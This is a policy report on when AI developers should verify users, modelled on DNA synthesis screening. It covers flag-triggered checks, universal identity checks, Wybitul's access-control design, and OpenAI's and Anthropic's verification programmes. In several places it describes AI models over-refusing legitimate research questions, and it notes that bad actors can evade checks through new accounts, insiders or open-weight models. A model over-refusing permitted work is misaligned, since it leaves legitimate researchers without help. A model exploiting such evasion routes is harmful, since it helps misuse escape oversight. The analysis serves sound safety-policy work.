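# When to verify AI users: checks triggered by flagged queries, and the model of DNA synthesis screening

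## How DNA synthesis companies decide which customers to check

AI models can now help with advanced biology, so the companies that run them have to decide when to check who is asking and why. Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar decision for longer, and have screened orders and customers under a shared protocol since 2009. Every customer must show who they are, and a customer whose order contains a worrying sequence must also show a good reason for wanting it.

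### Gene synthesis and the reasons for screening it

Gene synthesis means making DNA from chemicals instead of copying it from an organism. A customer uploads a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code (A, C, G and T), and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Biologists once had to extract a gene from an organism that carried it, but now they can order the gene, or a variant not found in any organism, and use it to develop vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests. Companies measure the length of DNA in nucleotides, the single letters of the sequence, and a typical bacterial gene is about a thousand nucleotides long. The same companies often sell RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and the term "synthetic nucleic acids" covers both.

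Nearly all synthetic DNA orders are harmless, and the worry is the small share of sequences that come from dangerous organisms. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and exporters need licences for the agents and genetic sequences on the Commerce Control List. These controls work best when a would-be attacker has to get a sample from somebody. Synthesis weakens them because a customer can order genetic material without access to the natural organism. The US Department of Health and Human Services gives this as the central reason for screening in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which sets out how the trade should handle orders.

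In 2009, several DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and reporting problematic orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government followed in 2010 with voluntary guidance for sellers of double-stranded DNA. The consortium updated its protocol in 2017, and HHS issued much broader guidance in 2023 after two rounds of public comment. The 2023 guidance also covers single-stranded DNA, RNA, resellers, and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

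### From order to shipment

Under the 2023 guidance, companies screen the sequence in each order and check the customer's identity. After that, some orders also go through a legitimacy check. The company then ships or refuses each order.

The sequence screen looks for a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to the harm a pathogen or toxin does. HHS gives providers (the companies that make and ship the product) a test for such sequences that software can run. The software cuts the order into windows of 200 nucleotides and finds the known sequence that each window most resembles. It does the same for the proteins that the DNA could encode, in windows of 66 amino acids. If the closest match belongs to an organism or toxin on one of the two federal lists, the window counts as a sequence of concern, unless the sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. This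 exception is important because living things share so much of their DNA. A dangerous bacterium and its harmless relative may carry the same gene for digesting sugar, so flagging that gene would not help the provider identify a dangerous order.

HHS calls this the "Best Match" approach. It picks the closest match, however weak the resemblance, so an unusual sequence with no close relatives can still be matched to a listed agent. Providers may use another method if they judge it at least as good. HHS also asked providers to shorten the window to 50 nucleotides by October 2026, and to consider the pieces of a customer's order together as well as individually.

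The definition of a sequence of concern has widened. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) explains that the 2010 guidance limited the term to sequences associated with an agent on the federal lists. The 2023 guidance keeps those lists as a starting point but adds that providers should, "as soon as it is practical to do so", treat any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as a sequence of concern, whichever organism it comes from. The evidence for including a sequence is published experimental data on the harm it does to a host or, if there are no such experiments, its similarity to a sequence whose function is known.

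This shifts screening from where a sequence comes from to what it does, which is much harder to determine. A list of organisms exists and has legal force, but HHS acknowledged in 2023 that a complete database of harmful functions "may not yet exist." It also warned that anyone who assembled one would have to guard it closely, because the collection itself would be dangerous. The older, list-based definition is too broad, because it covers harmless genes found only in a listed organism. HHS suggests that providers might keep a list of pathogen genes they can safely let pass.

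The next step is the identity check, which confirms that a person or organisation is who they say they are. HHS recommends "verifying the Customer identity for all orders", including those in which the software finds nothing. Providers should also compare the customer with the US government's consolidated list of restricted people, companies and institutions, and look further if a name appears to match. They should keep the contact name, organisation, address, email and telephone number, along with the sequence and where it was sent. A provider that does this already knows whom to ask when an order is flagged.

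What escalates is the legitimacy check, which establishes whether the customer has a credible, lawful reason for the order. In synthesis guidance it forms part of what the trade calls follow-up screening. The provider may ask for:

- the intended use of the material, or a research plan;
- the customer's institution or company, with a business licence or grant number;
- the name of the biosafety officer, the person responsible for safe handling of biological material there;
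- proof that the institution has reviewed and approved the work;
- a publication record, or a researcher's ORCID, a permanent identifier for scientists.

These kinds of evidence carry different weights. HHS says that proof of internal approval, or evidence of registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, can be enough on its own. An affiliation needs further support, such as a named biosafety officer, and a publication record might be paired with a research plan. The provider should seek only professional information, not details of the customer's private life. Customers who know that their order contains a sequence of concern can send the evidence with it to avoid follow-up emails. The later section on what a check can establish about a user discusses how much such evidence proves.

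A second trigger is the customer's own details and behaviour. HHS lists "red flags", any of which should lead to further questions: an address that does not match the company, a job unrelated to the stated use, a request to mislabel the package, an offer to pay more than the usual price, or unusual demands for secrecy. The sequence trigger is more systematic, because software examines every order in the same way.

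The provider holds the order until its questions are resolved. It ships the order if the answers are satisfactory; otherwise, it should refuse the order and contact the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. The provider keeps a record of every match, including those it judged innocent, along with the follow-up and the reasons for its decision, for at least three years and preferably eight.

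HHS wants manufacturers of benchtop machines to check that a buyer is legitimate before the sale, because they may never see what DNA the buyer later makes. This is a form of preapproval, which comes up again in the case for approving AI users in advance.

### Two invented orders

Suppose a doctoral student orders the gene for green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists attach to other molecules to make them glow. The order is about 720 nucleotides long and comes through her university's purchasing account. The software compares each window with known sequences, and every window matches jellyfish DNA or a laboratory version of the jellyfish gene. The provider confirms the account and the delivery address and finds no match on the restricted-party list. It then ships the gene and files the order without asking what she wants the gene for.

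On the same morning, a scientist at a twelve-person diagnostics company orders part of a gene from a virus on the federal list. He passes the same identity check as the student, but the software finds that several windows most closely resemble the listed virus. An employee of the provider reviews the match, agrees it is a sequence of concern, puts the order on hold and tells the customer why. The employee also asks what the material is for, who oversees biosafety at the company and whether anyone has reviewed the project. The scientist sends a description of the test he is developing, the approval of his institutional biosafety committee (a panel that reviews work with biological risks) and the name of the biosafety officer. The provider confirms these with the officer and ships the order several days late.

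The scientist did nothing suspicious. The sequence triggered the alarm, and developers of tests and vaccines have ordinary reasons to order such sequences. If the delivery address had turned out to be a flat, the biosafety officer could not be traced, and the scientist had stopped answering emails, the provider would still have no proof of bad intent. But under the guidance, unresolved concern would be enough to refuse the order and call the FBI.

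Customers without an institution are harder to assess. HHS gives the example of a hobbyist who wants an order sent to her home, which is one of the red flags. The provider finds that parts of the order could form a sequence of concern. She says she didn't know this and had generated the sequences for an experiment in storing data in DNA. The provider offers to ship the rest of the order. She then sends a research plan, several peer-reviewed articles and a newspaper clipping about her part in a synthetic biology competition, and receives the whole order. The example shows that amateurs can pass the check in principle, but few of them could provide several peer-reviewed articles.

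### Which rules bind in late 2026

The 2023 guidance is voluntary. The first attempt to tie federal funding to it came through AI policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to release its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for preparedness, explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the framework. Officials also planned to revisit the definition of a sequence of concern for orders from 13 October 2026 onwards, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained to providers.

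The framework's status was unclear when that date arrived. President Trump had rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, and in May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. Accounts from the following months disagree about how much of it remained. ASPR said the framework would be revised or replaced and promised an update. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a history of the rules with contributors from the research organisation RAND, describes the funding requirements as countermanded and the path forward as uncertain. Both accounts were written before the matter was settled.

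On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, fifteen months after the deadline in Order 14292. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear and biological security non-profit, reported a week later that the policy replaces the 2024 framework. The policy phases in and takes full effect in October 2027. From then on, anyone who spends federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesisers must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

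The main change is verification. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the old framework, but NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. A laboratory that commits a violation can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

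The new policy also changes what happens after an order is flagged. Under the 2023 guidance, providers report an order to the FBI when follow-up has failed to resolve their concerns. Under the new policy, according to NTI, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report any concerns that remain unresolved. An honest customer's order could therefore be reported to the authorities because of its sequence alone.

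According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a briefing from a company that trains researchers in compliance, the new policy will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance only when it is fully in force. In rough terms, as of December 2026, the new policy has replaced the 2024 framework in the United States, but its buying rules are still being phased in. The HHS guidance remains the fullest description of good practice, but a provider can legally ignore it as long as it follows the separate rules on select agents and exports. No federal statute requires a company to screen orders from privately funded customers.

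Opinion on the new policy is favourable, with reservations. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. But he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but he found some key terms vague and regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers are free to leave in place.

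The gap in coverage seems the most serious of these objections. A supplier with both public and private customers may well find it simplest to screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. That target suggests that the industry has not yet reached this level of screening.

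Only legislation can close the gap. In June, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record keeping. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole domestic market. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one bill for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

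The United Kingdom also issued voluntary screening guidance, in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) discusses these efforts alongside a similar one in New Zealand and argues that American rules may spread faster through trade than by treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American customers.

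### The counterpart in AI

A popular AI service receives too many queries for people to read each one first, so developers rely on a classifier, a program that sorts text or other input into categories, here by likely hazard. The classifier raises a flag to signal that a query, a conversation or a whole account may be hazardous. In DNA synthesis screening, a match to a sequence of concern is the same kind of signal. Both kinds of screening can produce false positives, which are harmless cases that get flagged, like the diagnostics company's order, and false negatives, which are harmful cases that don't get flagged.

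Unlike an AI query, however, a DNA order is a finite string that software can compare with a reference collection. Queries are written in ordinary language, and much of biology consists of dual-use questions, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so the hazard depends on who asks and why. A nurse, a vaccine developer, a worried parent or, very rarely, somebody who means harm might use the same words to ask, "How does this virus spread from person to person?"

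The discussion below compares three rules for checking users. Flag-triggered checking applies a stronger check to a user only after a flag. Universal verification requires every user to pass an identity check before using the service. A capability gate leaves the general service open but requires approval before anyone can use a defined set of sensitive models or functions, regardless of what they have asked before.

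The 2023 guidance on DNA synthesis includes three kinds of checks, although DNA synthesis is often used as a model only for checks triggered by a flag. Providers verify every customer's identity and investigate a customer's legitimacy after a flag, and manufacturers approve the buyers of benchtop machines before the sale. An AI developer that adopted only the checks after a flag would start from a weaker position than a DNA company. If it has only a user's email address, it has to find out both who the user is and what they want after the flag, and the user can abandon the account and open another.

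## The case for checking users only when a query is flagged

There is a strong argument for checking AI users only after a query is flagged. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an essay, a spreadsheet or a rash. Asking all of them for a passport would burden many people the developer has no reason to suspect, and the developer would learn little, since a passport doesn't show what its holder will ask. A flag gives the developer a reason to check someone and a specific request to ask them about.

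Waiting for a flag also lets a developer check each user more thoroughly. No company could read a research plan from every user of a popular service, but a small team could read plans from the few whose questions touch on dangerous biology. DNA synthesis companies already divide their effort this way. A developer that checks fewer people also holds fewer identity documents, so a data breach would expose less.

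Flagged users can gain too. A developer that can't check users has to either answer a dual-use question or refuse it, and either choice will be wrong for some of the people who ask. If it can check users, it can instead withhold the answer and tell the user how to qualify for it. A vaccine researcher who goes through the check loses some time and privacy, but she can get an answer that a flat refusal would have denied her.

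### Wybitul's access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) turned this idea into a design. Its opening example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which might come from an immunology student or from someone with bad intentions. A system that sees only the text will sometimes refuse the student (an over-refusal) and sometimes answer the other person (an under-refusal). AI models already try to infer the context from the rest of the conversation, but users can invent a job or a laboratory there. Identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates come from outside the chat, so they are harder to fake.

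Under Wybitul's proposal, the developer first works with experts to define content categories, which are groups of sensitive topics sorted by subject and risk. They could start from existing schemes such as biosafety levels, the grades of containment that laboratories use for different pathogens. These schemes are too coarse to use unchanged because they grade whole organisms, while a chatbot gives out smaller pieces of knowledge. The experts would split this knowledge into pieces and judge how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this can be done, since its schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But the approach may not work for some knowledge, because every piece of it is indispensable to harmless work.

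Each category then gets its own access rule. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are a moderate risk and require an identity check, for which commercial services charge roughly $2 per user. Viral surface proteins are a high risk and require a biosafety certificate. The identity check mainly leaves a record for investigators and discourages people who don't want to be identified. The certificate check costs more but is closer to a legitimacy check, because a certificate shows that somebody has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material.

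The system sorts the model's answers, so what counts is the information about to reach the user, however the user worded the question. Wybitul considers three ways to build this:

- **Separate models.** The developer trains models with different knowledge and sends each user to the one they qualify for. This is very secure, since an unauthorised user's model lacks the knowledge altogether, but a developer might need dozens of models.
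- **Expert modules.** The developer removes the sensitive knowledge from a model, then trains a new model that keeps each category in its own module. When a module switches on, an outside program looks up whether the user has clearance and stops the answer if not. Anyone who kept the module off to escape the lookup would also lose the knowledge inside it.
- **Separate classifiers.** A second program reads the answer and assigns it to a category. Developers already use classifiers like this. They have to be fast, though, so they are often less capable than the model they watch, and some harmful answers may get past them.

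Nobody had tested any of the three for sorting answers into risk categories when Wybitul wrote, and the expert modules existed only on paper.

Finally, the system's response depends on the category and on how confident the classifier is. If the classifier is confident that an answer is restricted, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock it. In a borderline case, the system might let the model write the answer but keep more detailed records and review the text before the user sees it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions. A flag identifies the subject of an answer and does not mean the user is under suspicion, just as a scientist is not under suspicion for ordering a sequence of concern.

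### When the offer leaves no user worse off

Wybitul argues that access controls can be a "strict improvement" for legitimate users if the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 virology questions a day, then starts offering verification instead. If users verify for 600 of those questions, they get answers to them, and the other 400 are still refused, as they would have been before.

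The argument is weaker on safety. If one of the 1,000 intends harm, under the new rule he can get an answer by passing the check, which the old rule would have denied him. Wybitul says that safety "need not be hurt" if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all such people. A biosafety certificate might be strict enough, but a $2 identity check seems less likely to be, since a determined person with a valid passport would pass it.

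The argument fails if the developer also requires verification for answers it now gives freely. A nurse who asks how a virus spreads gets an answer today. If the developer restricts that answer, she has to get verified or go without, and she is worse off either way. Wybitul accepts this and says that even a perfect system would burden legitimate users.

A developer might still check users on questions they can now ask freely, because over-refusals are only half of the problem. A person can learn a good deal from questions that each look ordinary, and a check attached only to refusals doesn't apply to those questions. Such a check takes nothing away from users and widens access, but at best it leaves safety unchanged, so any gain in safety has to come from the additional checks.

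Developers may also find it hard to keep limiting checks to queries they would otherwise have refused. A developer that offers verification loses less by refusing a question, because the user can still get an answer by verifying, so it may start to refuse questions it once answered. Each new refusal would then look like another chance to verify, although the user had lost an answer that used to require no check.

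### What a check on all pathogen questions would cost

Wybitul thinks the trade is worth making in pathogen biology for two reasons. First, in a study the paper cites, frontier models had more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, than 94 per cent of expert virologists. Second, Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens, however innocent, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

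The estimate comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The dataset groups conversations into topics and gives each topic's share of the total. From the narrowest topics, Wybitul selected those whose descriptions contained a fragment such as "microb", "virus", "immune", "genom" or "infect", and excluded any that contained one of a few others, including "nutri" and "agric". The remaining topics made up 0.85 per cent of the total, or about 8,500 conversations. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98 per cent.

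Wybitul calls 0.85 per cent an upper limit on the friction, since a real system would pick its targets more carefully. The figure is only a rough count of pathogen questions. The search also matched "neuro" and words beginning with "cell", so it included neuroscience and ordinary cell biology, but it would have missed a topic described only with words like "vaccine" or "toxin". It also left out companies that build Claude into their own software, where drug developers are more likely to be found.

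Wybitul notes that Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of filters, wrongly refuse around 0.5 per cent of queries, and suggests that developers who tolerate that could probably tolerate 0.85 per cent. The comparison is a fair guide to scale, but the figures count different things. A wrongful refusal denies a harmless user an answer, while a check delays the user and need not be repeated for the same category once passed.

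A small share of queries can also involve a large share of users. If pathogen questions came evenly from all users, a person with 100 conversations a year would have a 57 per cent chance of being checked at least once. In practice, the questions surely cluster among biologists, doctors and students, so fewer people would be checked, but the checks would interrupt their work. How the 0.85 per cent is spread across users matters as much as its size, and the estimate doesn't cover this.

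Wybitul also recognises two drawbacks that the percentage does not measure. The system links users' real names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. And some countries do not issue the certificates it would rely on, so developers would need to approve researchers there by hand.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began using a form of flag-triggered checking for cybersecurity in February 2026. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI faced the same difficulty that Wybitul described in biology. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in code and may want either to repair the code or to break into it.

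OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an initial system in which classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Some of the company's software displayed a notice about the switch. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity on a web page, and businesses could request access for a whole team. Users could also report flags they thought were mistaken. OpenAI expected the classifiers to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and wanted very few people to need the verification programme. Because joining would not suit everyone, it also planned to move most checks from the account to the individual request.

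If OpenAI would otherwise have blocked all suspicious work on the new model, the offer to verify could only help honest users. But if it would otherwise have released the model without the classifiers, some security professionals lost access they would have had, and they had to verify to get it back.

In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The top tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, starting with vetted organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the plan as a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The identity check was ordinary. Users sent a photo of a government ID to Persona, an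 identity-checking company, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

By May, a refusal could come with an explicit invitation to join the programme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The standard model might return the invitation with a notice that the chat had been flagged, while a verified user got the demonstration. OpenAI also began to protect verified accounts, since anyone who takes one over gains its privileges. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with sign-in methods that are much harder to steal.

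In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI also published a test of how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, including developing attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

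The first two figures differ so little because Blue access removes the outside filters but not the model's trained tendency to refuse. A developer that wants verified users to get answers to the hardest questions therefore has to change the model as well as the filter. The test consisted of requests that Blue was never meant for, so it does not show that Blue is useless for everyday defence.

OpenAI set out the tiers as follows in late 2026:

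| Access | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Normal safeguards, with no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models; normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra as well; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and to GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

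Individual applicants face more steps than they did in February. They need a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. Only then can applicants verify their identity, and OpenAI may still turn them down after weighing the risk, the intended use and how much they could contribute to cyber defence. A member who switches off the security settings can lose approval, and must then verify again and reapply. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision and safeguards can still block an approved user's request.

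In February, a user flagged under Trusted Access could verify and return to the best coding model available. By late 2026, an independent researcher flagged on GPT-6.2 Astra could pass every check open to individuals and still face that model's normal safeguards, because only Red relaxes them. For the most capable models, Trusted Access is now mainly a way to control which organisations get additional capabilities, though individuals can still verify on the models a step below.

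### Anthropic's selective identity checks

Anthropic has asked selected Claude users for government identification since April 2026, and it has explained the triggers in different ways. A spokesperson said that month that the checks covered a small number of cases with signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June, Anthropic revised its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to cover the documents it would collect. A second spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the change applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

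The company's written terms are broader than either explanation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a verification request when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The Miami Herald noticed the same mismatch in June. If the spokespeople were right, Anthropic's checks are triggered by flags. The written terms would also allow Anthropic to check people it had no reason to suspect, or to require verification for certain features.

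The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. It may also ask for a live selfie. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the revised policy covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that some American states may protect as biometric data. Someone who verifies for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

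Persona collects and holds the images here too. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says that it does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, and that it shares them with nobody except its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires it.

A user whose check fails can try again several times and then contact Anthropic through a help form. Appeals against bans go through a separate form to the company's Safeguards team. A user who passes the check can still be banned. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic listed possible reasons, including repeated policy violations, an account opened from an unsupported country, and a user being under 18. By October, some users were complaining that they had been banned after verifying with Russian documents, Meduza reported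 in *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

This process checks a user's identity after a flag but, unlike DNA screening, does not go on to check legitimacy. Anthropic could not learn from any of the listed documents why a person had asked about a virus. An identity check may be enough for fraud or under-age use, where the company mostly needs to know who the user is, but it would not settle a dual-use question.

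Anthropic has a closer equivalent for security work. Users who are blocked by cyber safeguards from doing work they believe is legitimate can use a form, *Cyber Use Case*, to request an adjustment. The form leads to the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* explains that people on ordinary paid plans can apply for one tier, Defense Access, and organisations with enterprise or developer accounts can apply for any.

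### What carries over to biology

OpenAI's programme concerns cybersecurity, and only its first half, in which a classifier flags a request and a weaker model answers it, has a working counterpart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that flags both harmful and dual-use biology requests and sends them to a less capable model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, from August 2026, lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the fields affected and concludes that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development.

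The second half, the offer to verify, has been slower to arrive. A security tester whose query is blocked can apply to have the block relaxed, but virologists have had no comparable way to apply. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that its Fable models will continue to block professional biology queries for now. The company is setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. Those scientists get approval before they use the models, so the programme is a capability gate.

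Developers have reasons to be more cautious in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI wants to arm defenders quickly because attackers will soon have capable models too, and a defender who finds a software flaw first can have it repaired, sometimes within days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer. A developer that verifies the wrong person can close the account but cannot take back an answer. Wybitul's design allows for this by requiring a biosafety certificate before the riskiest answers, which is much more than the passport and selfie that Anthropic requests. A developer offering verification to flagged biologists would probably need a similar check, and would have to accept that many honest users could not pass it on the day they were flagged.

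## The case for verifying every user first

A flag-triggered check can be as strict as the developer likes, but it reaches only people whose questions raise a flag. Someone who plans harm and asks nothing alarming remains an ordinary, anonymous customer. The argument for universal verification starts from this gap and has four premises:

1. A harmful project can consist of questions that each look ordinary.
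2. A check that waits for a flag misses a person who asks only such questions.
3. A verified identity on every account deters misuse, makes bans harder to evade and leaves a record for investigators.
4. These benefits justify the cost of checking everybody.

The first premise is plausible in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that weapons work and ordinary research often use the same materials and technology, which makes them hard to tell apart. The second premise follows from the first, unless a classifier can find a pattern across many harmless-looking questions, which a later section examines. The fourth depends on costs that the report also discusses later.

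Even if the first two premises are true, the case for universal verification depends mostly on the third. Suppose a man spends two months asking a chatbot about immunology, laboratory suppliers and how to read scientific papers, and none of his questions raises a flag. Under universal verification, he would show his passport on the first day and then get the same answers he would have received anonymously under flag-triggered checking. Verifying him makes a difference only if the passport request deters him, the developer already has a reason to exclude him, or someone tries to find him later.

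### Deterrence and exclusion

Writers on AI often call identity checks "know your customer", or KYC, a term from banking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, argues that such checks deter misuse and make repeat attempts harder, since a user who loses access must pass the check again to regain it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make a similar case for checking buyers of very large amounts of computing power. They expect verified identity to discourage misuse and let sellers trace and revoke access.

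These expectations are reasonable but largely untested. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions AI models should refuse, notes that nobody has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

Verification probably deters some people much more than others. A lone amateur with a job and a family may well give up when asked for a passport. An organised group needs only one member with a clean record, and a state can issue its own identity documents. Insiders, such as scientists with legitimate posts, can pass under their own names, and Chan and colleagues warn that they can bypass verification and monitoring entirely. People who want their actions to be known have no reason to fear a record of them.

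Identity checks deter less capable attackers best. That still has some value, because the most capable attackers may need AI least. Chan and colleagues suggest that states gain relatively little from AI because they already have specialists and laboratories, while lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting. Even a check that deterred only amateurs would deter some people whom a chatbot would help, although many of them would fail in the laboratory anyway.

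Exclusion works differently because a developer needs a reason to exclude someone. The person might be on a government list of restricted people, but someone planning a first offence is unlikely to be. More often, the reason would be that the developer had already banned the person's account. A banned user can open a new account within minutes if it requires only an email address, but has to find another person's passport if it requires one.

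Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can already verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. If the same rule covered every user, a developer could also judge a person's questions together instead of seeing a few in each account.

But something has to prompt the ban, usually a flag or a report from another person. Universal verification makes a ban last longer but doesn't help the developer decide whom to ban. A person banned by one developer could also show the same valid passport to another, unless the two shared information. Chan and colleagues suggest shared logging among DNA providers for the same reason, since no single company can see what a customer has ordered elsewhere.

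### Users who can go elsewhere

People can also use an AI model without an account. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download them and run the model. After that, every safeguard that Chan and colleagues discuss "becomes unenforceable", in their words, because monitoring, revoking access and screening answers all depend on the developer controlling the model.

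The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Chan and colleagues, who appear to cite the same study, say it assessed 57 tools in detail, so the 61.5 per cent is about eight tools out of thirteen. In another survey, of 375 tools, only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

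These are specialised programs that do things like design proteins, so the figures are weak evidence of where a novice would go with ordinary questions. For chatbots, the value of a passport check depends on how far the best downloadable model lags behind the best one that a company runs itself. While the gap is large, the check keeps the extra capability from people who haven't been verified, but if the gap is small, a determined person loses little by avoiding the check and the burden falls mostly on honest users. Running a large model at home also takes money and some skill, so some people who dislike an identity check won't go to the trouble.

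The open-weight objection also applies to checks triggered by flags, but it is a stronger objection to universal verification. A service that admits anonymous users can still run classifiers on their queries. If it requires everyone to show identification, some of the people it would most like to monitor may switch to a model on their own computer, where no developer sees their queries. To prevent this, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international agreement not to release the weights of models that match expert virologists. Without some such limit, universal verification protects only models whose weights have not been released.

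### Attribution

After an attack or the discovery of a plot, a verified account could help investigators identify the user. How much verification helps depends on what the developer already knows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of companies that rent out computing power, lists the customer data these companies already collect, including names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, though customers can fake much of it. An AI developer probably holds similar data on paying subscribers, so a passport check would add little to what it knows about an honest subscriber, but much more about someone using a free account with a throwaway email address.

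A name is also of limited use by itself. Investigators would want to know what the person asked, so the developer would have to keep conversations linked to real names for as long as they might be needed. And the account holder may have lent the account to somebody else, though the police would still have a person to question.

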